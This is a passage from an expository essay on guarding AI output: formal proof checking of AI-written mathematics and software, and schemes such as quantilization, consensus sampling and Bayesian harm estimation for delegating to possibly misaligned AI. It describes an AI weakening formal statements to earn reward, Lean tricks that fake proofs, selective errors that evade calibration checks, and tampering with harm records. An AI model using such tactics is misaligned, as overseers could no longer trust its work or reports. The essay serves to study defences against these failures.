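For mathematics, the checker is a *proof assistant*, such as Lean or Rocq. A person or an AI writes a statement and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the *kernel* checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that a language model's fabrications do no harm here, since the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

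In November 2026, a guard of this kind accepted a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which had been open since 2008. The theorem concerns quantum computers that answer a yes-or-no question about a long string of bits. It implies that, for all but a small fraction of strings, an ordinary computer can estimate the quantum computer's probability of answering yes without needing exponentially more reads of the string.

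According to Physical Superintelligence's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the company's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of its run. The system later improved the result twice, and Lean accepted the final version.

Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, hadn't yet understood the proof but believed it because it had a Lean certificate and human experts had gone through it and understood it. Such caution is reasonable, since an earlier attempt he blogged about in 2019 turned out to be wrong.

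The Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems, had a certificate well before any human understood the proof. OpenAI released the proof in October 2026 along with 371 other results. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. A human referee might have rejected it for that reason, but the paper's readability doesn't affect how Lean's kernel checks the formal version.

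These problems had no classical solver to fall back on. If the AI had failed, the guard would simply have produced nothing.

### Proofs about software

A proof assistant can also check statements about programs, such as "this program never crashes". Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the proofs came to 180 million lines. Nobody has to read them all, because Rocq's kernel checked them.

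The project started from existing *fuzz tests*, which run part of a library on huge numbers of generated inputs to see if it crashes. It turned each test into a formal statement about every input up to a set size. The left-hand column below summarises the project's scope, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

| What the proofs cover | What they leave out |
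|---|---|
| 239 entry points used by the fuzz tests | Other ways of calling the same libraries |
| Every input under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| Single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V chips | Programs with several threads, and versions compiled for other chips |
| A model of Linux with a fixed amount of memory | Differences between the model and a real machine |
| The program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion | Wrong results that set off none of these |

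Claude also patched bugs it found along the way. In those cases the proof applies to the patched code, so anyone still running the old version has no guarantee.

*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a similar proof for a program compiled for x86, which is much more common than RISC-V in laptops and servers. Both projects verified the compiled program instead of the source code, so their proofs hold even if the compiler has bugs.

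"Never crashes" is a weak property, because a program that exits immediately without doing anything also has it. The Russian technology site OpenNET, in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), reports that Claude also proved a stronger property: the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a widely used compression format, follows the published standard.

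*AlphaProof Code* (2026), by Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google, describes how AI agents proved security properties of the software behind the Signal messaging app. One property is that two people's messages stay secret in specified circumstances after an attacker obtains some of their keys. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust because they define the security properties and what each machine instruction does. A person guided the agent that wrote the specifications, and the guard accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specifications.

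This reduces the amount to review by a factor of 250, but 26,000 lines is still a lot. The proofs also cover less than the headline suggests. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that they cover a small test program for one-to-one sessions and messaging, not the whole Signal library.

### When the formal statement is wrong

The kernel checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement, so a proof can pass even when the statement isn't what anyone wanted. Suppose an engineer asks for a sorting program and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a proof assistant will correctly accept a proof that it does. The specification also has to require that the output contains exactly the same items as the input, which is why Sha's guard allowed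 the fast sorting program only to rearrange items.

Errors can be much harder to spot. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from the benchmark FaithformBench. The benchmark's researchers gave an AI the deliberately false step "$3^x=5$, so $3^{x+2}=51$" to translate into Lean. (The right answer is 45.) The translation looked faithful except that it declared $x$ to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies $3^x=5$, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

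A guard can catch this mistake by also requiring a proof that the assumptions can be satisfied, but that wouldn't catch a statement that is merely too weak. Tolmach and Klaus warn that an AI rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement when the real one is hard or false.

Such mistakes are common. In one cited study, 89.5% of an AI agent's translations of graduate-level mathematics were valid Lean, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. In another, language models that judged AI-written software specifications missed a quarter of the faulty ones. It therefore seems unwise to let one model write both the statement and the proof and rely on a second model to review them.

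A proof can also be about a description of a program that doesn't match the program itself. When researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how Etcd, a widely used database, keeps its copies in agreement, it gave essentially a textbook version of the underlying method, taken from the appendix of a well-known paper. The description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating code into a description by fixed rules that people can verify, or at least running the description and the real program on the same inputs and comparing the results.

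These risks are smaller for a famous conjecture, because the statement is short, experts have used it for years, and many of them will read the Lean version. A company's internal software may have thousands of lines of specification that only a few people look at.

### Faults in the checker and around it

The guard also fails if the checker accepts an invalid proof. A kernel is small enough for experts to examine closely, but the software around it is larger. In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, the pseudonymous author Sonny built seven tiny Lean files that all compile. One is legitimate, five appear to prove that $2+2=5$, and one appears to prove that 1 is a prime number.

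Three of the six tricks change the meaning of a symbol or definition, so the kernel correctly accepts a proof of a different statement from the one it appears to prove. Only a person who reads the definitions will notice. Two others rely on an extra assumption or an unfinished step, which shows up when Lean is used to list everything the proof assumes. The last one bypasses the kernel, and only rechecking the finished proof exposes it. An operator who accepts proofs from an untrusted AI should therefore set the statement and definitions beforehand, list the assumptions, and recheck the proof with a separate program.

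Even a sound proof covers only part of a running system. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a compression program, and proved it correct in Lean, as kirancodes.me describes. Someone then used Claude to test it over 105 million runs, as jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) summarises. The testing found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it did find two bugs outside what the proofs covered, including one in the supporting software that Lean programs need to run.

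Many tasks have no feasible check. It's easy to confirm that a delivery route is shorter than 100 kilometres, but there is no known quick way to confirm in general that a route is the shortest. A guard can still accept any route that beats the classical solver's, which is often enough. A kernel can't check an essay, a business plan or a medical opinion, because nobody can write down a complete formal statement of what makes the answer right.

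## Delegating to an AI that may be misaligned

Anyone who uses an AI for work that no program can check has to rely on the AI's judgment. Most of the black box's mistakes so far have been accidents, but a *misaligned* AI, which pursues some aim other than its designer's, may deliberately choose which mistakes to make.

Suppose an AI makes 10,000 decisions and gets 1% of them wrong. A mistake does 1,000 units of damage in ten of the cases and 1 unit in all the others. If the errors fall at random, their expected total damage is about 200 units. If the AI chooses where to go wrong, it can include the ten most damaging cases, and its 100 errors then do 10,090 units of damage, about 50 times as much at the same error rate.

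The ski-rental bound, the braking filter and the proof kernel cover deliberate errors, because they hold whatever the AI advises. Guards that assume past errors are a fair sample of future ones are more vulnerable to them, because an AI that could tell calibration questions from real ones could answer only the calibration questions honestly.

### A doctor, an AI and a 60% success rate

Fudenberg and Liang (2026), in *Friend or Foe*, study how much to delegate to an AI whose aims are unknown. They point out that an AI may be misaligned without being malicious or deceptive, simply because it learned to pursue something measurable that differs from the real goal. More information usually improves decisions made with an ordinary prediction system, but it can help a misaligned AI do damage, because the data that show who should receive a treatment also show whom it would harm.

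In their model, a designer decides who receives a treatment. Treating a patient who benefits is worth 1, treating a patient who doesn't is worth −1, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. The designer knows what share of each group of patients would benefit, but not which patients. There are two ways to limit the AI:

- The *treatment rate* fixes what share of each group the AI must treat. This is easy to audit, even if nobody can judge the individual choices.
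- *Information limits* restrict the AI's data so that no patient's chance of success, given those data, falls outside a chosen range.

Both the best case and the worst case assume that the data are as useful for the AI's goal as the limits allow. The AI is aligned in the best case and is trying to minimise the designer's payoff in the worst case.

If treatment would benefit 60 of 100 patients and harm the other 40, treating everyone has a payoff of 60 − 40 = 20, or 0.2 per patient. A fully informed AI could instead be required to treat exactly 60 patients. An aligned AI would choose the 60 who benefit, for a payoff of 0.6 per patient. A misaligned one would choose all 40 who would be harmed and 20 who would benefit, for a payoff of −0.2. Without the fixed treatment rate, it would treat only the 40, for a payoff of −0.4.

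| Share treated | Payoff if the AI is aligned | Payoff if it is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 80% | 0.4 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.6 | −0.2 |

Each gain in the best case comes with an equal loss in the worst case. Fudenberg and Liang prove this for any collection of groups when the AI's information is unrestricted. Changing the treatment rate changes the size of the gain and the loss but keeps them equal. A designer who cares more about the worst case than the best should therefore ignore the AI, and one who cares more about the best case should let it pick the full 60%.

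Asking the AI for each patient's chance of success and treating everyone above 50% is no better, because a misaligned AI could then manipulate how many patients are treated as well as which ones.

### Why the information limits are one-sided

Limiting the AI's information can improve the exchange, but only if the designer limits the right kind. Suppose the data can show that a patient is certain to be harmed, but never that a patient has more than an 80% chance of benefiting. In the best case for the designer, the data divide the patients into 75 with an 80% chance and 25 with no chance. An aligned AI treats the 75, which is worth 0.45 per patient. A misaligned AI that must also treat 75 leaves out 25 of the patients with an 80% chance, and the payoff is still 0.05 per patient.

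| Information limit | Share treated | Aligned | Misaligned | Possible gain over treating everyone | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| No chance of success above 80% | 75% | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| No chance of success below 20% | 50% | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The last row limits the wrong kind of information, which makes the exchange worse than having no limits. The default in this group is to treat everyone, so an aligned AI helps by finding patients to leave out, which requires recognising those the treatment would harm. A misaligned AI does damage by leaving out patients who would have benefited, which requires recognising patients it would clearly help. The designer should therefore allow information about who would be harmed and limit information about who would clearly benefit.

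In a group with a success rate below 50%, the default is to treat nobody, and the limits on the AI are reversed. It should be free to recognise clear successes, but may need limits on recognising clear failures.

How tight the limit should be depends on how much weight the designer gives to the worst case. By Fudenberg and Liang's formula, the designer should set no limits for the 60% group if that weight is below 30%. As the weight rises from 30% to 83%, the cap on the chance of success should fall gradually from 100% to 60%. Above 83%, the designer should ignore the AI. If the designer couldn't limit information, they should ignore the AI at any weight above 50%.

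### Which groups to delegate first

Fudenberg and Liang also prove that a cautious designer should delegate first in the groups whose success rates are closest to 50%. Their example has three age groups. The last column, calculated from their formula, gives the weight on the worst case at which the designer should stop using the AI.

| Age group | Success rate | Stop using the AI at |
|---|---|---|
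| 18–39 | 44% | 90% |
| 40–75 | 70% | 71% |
| 75+ | 10% | 56% |

This is because information limits protect some groups better than others. In the oldest group, a misaligned AI would pick patients with almost no chance of success. The average chance in that group is 10%, so no limit can guarantee more than 10% for the patients it picks. In the youngest group, a limit can guarantee a chance of up to 44%, at which treatment nearly breaks even.

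The model assumes that the AI is either wholly aligned or wholly hostile, and that it decides only once, so the designer can't learn about its aims from results. Fudenberg and Liang also let the designer choose the information limits, and leave open how to derive them from real data. These limits seem the hardest part of the model to apply, since a capable AI may infer more from a scan or a page of notes than the designer thinks possible.

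### Quantilization: picking at random from the best ordinary actions

In this model, the designer can lose at most 1 on each patient. When a single action might do enormous harm, the designer needs to limit how likely the AI is to take it. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a way to do this, called *quantilization*, in a 2016 workshop paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises.

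The guard starts from a *trusted distribution* $D$, which might give the probability that a careful person would take each action. The AI scores the actions, and the guard draws one at random from the top fraction $q$ of $D$, ranked by score. With $q=0.01$, it draws from the 1% of $D$ that the AI scores highest, and with $q=1$, it imitates the person. A smaller $q$ means more trust in the AI.

The guarantee takes two lines to prove. Let $Q(a)$ be the probability that the guard chooses action $a$. Restricting the draw to a fraction $q$ of the distribution can multiply an action's probability by at most $1/q$, so

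$$Q(a)\le\frac{D(a)}{q}.$$

Now let $c(a)\ge 0$ be any cost. Multiplying both sides by $c(a)$ and adding up over all actions gives

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac1q\sum_a D(a)\,c(a).$$

The expected cost is therefore at most $1/q$ times what it would be under the trusted distribution. The proof doesn't use the AI's scores, so the bound holds even if the AI gives the highest scores to the most harmful actions. The bound also covers harms that nobody has thought of, because $c$ can be any non-negative cost.

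Suppose one in a million of a careful person's actions would cause a disaster. With $q=0.01$, each action the guarded system takes has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one. The chance is that high only if every disastrous action scores in the top 1%. If the scores are unrelated to disasters, the chance stays at one in a million. An AI that always took its top-scoring action could cause a disaster every time.

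A guard can do this without listing every possible action. It can draw 1,000 actions from the trusted distribution, have the AI rank them, and pick one of the top ten at random. Each of the 1,000 then has at most a 1-in-10 chance of being picked, compared with 1 in 1,000 if the guard ignored the ranking. The expected harm is therefore at most 100 times that of the trusted distribution, as before.

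Taylor also proved that no other method achieves a higher expected score under the same limit. If a method took some action more than $1/q$ times as often as the trusted distribution does, an adversary could break the limit by assigning all the cost to that action. Every action therefore has a maximum probability, and the expected score is highest when the highest-scoring actions get their maximum.

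A more common approach is to maximise the score minus a penalty for unusual actions. *When to use quantilization* explains why this doesn't give the same protection. Such a system still tends to settle on one action, and the hidden harm from that action may be unlimited.

### Objections to quantilization

The trusted distribution may not be safe. If one in a thousand ordinary actions would cause a disaster, the bound with $q=0.01$ is one in ten. The designer can at least test the trusted distribution without involving the AI, by sampling actions from the distribution and looking for harm. But showing with 95% confidence that the rate of harm is below one in a million takes about 3 million samples, all of them harmless.

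A record that looks harmless on average can also hide large costs. Suppose half of a person's actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half a hidden cost of 1,000. The average effect is zero, but the top 1% might all be actions with the hidden cost, and the guarded system would then lose 1,000 every time. The bound still holds, because it counts only costs and the person's expected cost was already 500, but it isn't useful here.

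*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that quantilization has the best guarantee when hidden costs can be large but hidden benefits can't. If both are unlimited, only pure imitation has any guarantee. This is a reason to use quantilization for narrow tasks, where the value of a good result is known, rather than for open-ended ones.

Small risks also add up. At 1 in 10,000 per action, a system that takes 10,000 actions has a 63% chance of causing at least one disaster, compared with 1% under the trusted distribution. Some harms also come from combinations, such as two files that are harmless separately but form working malware together. If the guard treats each choice separately, each file can be 100 times as likely as under the trusted distribution, so the pair can be 10,000 times as likely, and a combination of three can be a million times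 as likely.

The guard can avoid this by quantilizing whole plans instead of single steps, which keeps the factor at 100 for the complete plan. But this gives the AI less influence, because taking the best 1% of two-step plans is far less selective than taking the best 1% at each step, which keeps only one plan in 10,000.

A factor of 100 may also be more than anyone would accept. If the trusted rate is one in a million and the highest tolerable rate is one in 100,000, then $q$ can't be below 0.1. How much this matters depends on how the scores are spread. If they follow a bell curve, the benefit of a smaller $q$ grows slowly while the risk grows quickly:

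| $q$ | Average score, in standard deviations above the trusted average | Highest possible disaster rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1 in 1,000 |

Lowering $q$ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the average score by about half but the possible risk tenfold, so a moderate $q$ looks sensible unless the very best actions are exceptionally valuable.

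Carey tested the method on three simulated tasks in which the score differed from the real goal. In one, a hopping robot had to move forward without falling, but its score measured only how far it leaned forward. A network trained to maximise the score leaned forward and fell over. Carey trained other networks to imitate only the highest-scoring human demonstrations, which approximates quantilization.

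On all three tasks, these networks did better at the real goal than the ones that maximised the score. On the hopping task, imitating the top 1% also did much better than plain imitation of all the demonstrations, but on the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only task that met the conditions of the guarantee. The networks also only approximated the distribution that the theorem describes, so these results are better evidence about usefulness than about safety.

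### Setting the limit from data

Quantilization needs no record of past harm, which is an advantage for disasters that haven't happened yet. For more common harms, data can show how far a new policy may safely depart from a trusted one. *Conformal Policy Control* limits the new policy with a cap $\beta$:

$$\pi_\beta(a\mid x)\;\propto\;\min\big\{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid x),\;\beta\,\pi_{\text{trusted}}(a\mid x)\big\}.$$

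Here $x$ is the situation and $\pi(a\mid x)$ is the probability of action $a$ in that situation. Suppose the trusted policy chooses A 90% of the time and B 10%, while the new policy chooses A 20% and B 80%. With $\beta=2$, the formula gives 0.2 for both actions, so after rescaling, the guarded policy chooses each action half the time. A very small $\beta$ makes the guarded policy the same as the trusted policy, and a large one makes it the same as the new policy.

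The guard sets $\beta$ using a record of the trusted policy's actions and the harm they did. If a candidate policy takes some action twice as often as the trusted one, past cases of that action count double. The guard estimates the candidate's risk this way, then adds an allowance for the next case being as bad as possible. It starts with the smallest $\beta$, raises it step by step, and stops before the total exceeds the target.

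Testing every $\beta$ and picking the largest one that looked safe would favour values whose risk the data happened to underestimate. Even with the cautious search, the theorem has an extra term for how much the chosen $\beta$ would change if one past case were replaced. With a target of 20%, losses between 0 and 1, and an average relative change of 5%, the guaranteed limit is 24%.

In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences in a simplified version of protein design, where sequences that break the rules are useless. Without the guard, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the rules. The guard limited this rate, and with targets above 60%, the guarded model found slightly better sequences than the unguarded one, probably because it wasted fewer attempts.

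The theorem doesn't depend on how anyone trained the new policy, which makes it attractive when the AI's aims are in doubt. But like the filters for language model answers, it bounds only average harm and assumes that situations keep arising with the same frequencies, so it gives little protection against an AI that misbehaves only in rare situations. The method also needs the policies' exact probabilities, and in practice it approximates the theorem's weights. A target of 1 in 10,000 requires roughly 10,000 past cases before the guard can allow any departure, so the method is also poorly suited to very rare disasters.

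### When nobody knows which model to trust

An operator may have several models and believe that most of them are safe without knowing which. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) presents a guard that releases an answer only if enough of the models could plausibly have written it. With $k$ models, of which it relies on at least $s$ being safe, it works as follows:

1. It picks a model at random and draws an answer from it.
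2. It calculates the probability that each model would give this answer, and averages the $s$ smallest of these probabilities.
3. It divides this by the average over all $k$ models, and releases the answer with the resulting probability.
4. If it rejects the answer, it tries again, and after $R$ failed rounds it gives no answer.

Suppose there are three models, $s=2$, and the models give an ordinary answer with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The two smallest probabilities average 0.15 and all three average 0.2, so the guard releases the answer 0.15/0.2 = 75% of the times it is drawn. If one model gives a harmful answer with probability 0.9 and the other two each give it with probability one in a million, the guard releases that answer about once in every 300,000 times it is drawn.

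In each round, the chance of releasing a particular answer equals the average of the $s$ smallest probabilities that the models assign to it. This can't exceed the average probability that the safest $s$ models assign to it, so the risk across all rounds is at most $R$ times the average risk of those models. $R$ has the same effect as $1/q$ in quantilization.

However, the guard often gives no answer. It never gives one if no two of the three models could produce the same wording, which is a serious obstacle for long texts. The guarantee also fails if fewer than $s$ models are safe, for example because they all learned the same bad goal from the same data. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) extends the method by tracking acceptance probabilities after failed rounds and excluding models that appear unsafe for the task.

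### Estimating the probability of harm before each action

All these limits apply to actions in general. A guard could instead estimate how likely each proposed action is to cause harm, and block it if the estimate is too high. But the data limit how accurately the guard can model the world.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose keeping a list of theories about the world, each with a probability that the guard updates as data arrive. Suppose three theories remain and the AI proposes an action:

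| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance that the action causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 8% | 30% |
| C | 2% | 90% |

The average chance of harm is 4.3%, so a guard that blocks anything above 10% would allow the action. But if B is true, the real chance is 30%. Bengio and colleagues therefore use the highest estimate among the plausible theories. The guard ranks the theories from most to least probable and counts a theory as plausible if it has at least a set share of the combined probability of itself and all those above it. With a cut-off of 5%, the guard keeps A and B and estimates a 30% chance of harm. With a cut-off of 1%, it also keeps C, and the estimate rises to 90%.

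The estimate is high enough whenever the true theory is among those kept. Let $p$ be the true theory's initial probability. As data arrive, one divided by its current probability never rises on average, like a bettor's money in a game that doesn't favour the bettor, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 1 in 20. With at least 95% probability, then, the true theory's probability never falls below $0.05p$, and any cut-off smaller than that keeps the theory on the list throughout. The data don't have to be independent, so the bound can apply to an agent whose own actions affect what it observes.

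With 1,000 theories that are equally likely at the start, however, the cut-off must be below 1 in 20,000. The guard then keeps some very improbable theories, and one of them will often make a harmless action look dangerous. (Bengio and colleagues have a simpler bound for independent data from a fixed source, but it holds only after enough data, and the theorem doesn't give the amount.)

The guard was tested on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers, which explodes if a payout is too high. With a very low threshold, the guard blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With a high threshold, it rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. At thresholds in between, it did about as well as a guard that used the average. The threshold for each action also has to be far below the overall risk anyone would accept. If every action has a 10% chance of an explosion,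 a game of 25 actions has a 93% chance of ending in one.

The main assumption is that the true theory is on the list. If it isn't, even the most cautious theory may underestimate the danger. The guard must also calculate the probabilities correctly. This is infeasible for any realistic set of theories, so Bengio and colleagues expect a neural network to approximate the probabilities, which would make part of the guard a black box too.

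They also consider an agent that tampers with the record of harm. Two theories, "this signal means harm" and "this signal means that someone recorded harm", fit the data equally well until the recording fails. A cautious enough guard keeps both theories, so it can block the first attempt at tampering if the first theory counts tampering as harm.

Bengio and colleagues leave open how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in an imperfect estimator. Suppose the estimator wrongly passes one dangerous action in 10,000. That may be good enough if dangerous proposals are rare accidents, but an agent that can try 100,000 variations of a dangerous action will find about ten that pass. Quantilization could help, because the agent would only rank actions drawn from the trusted distribution. With $q=0.01$, dangerous actions that fool the estimator would be at most 100 times as common as they are in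 that distribution.
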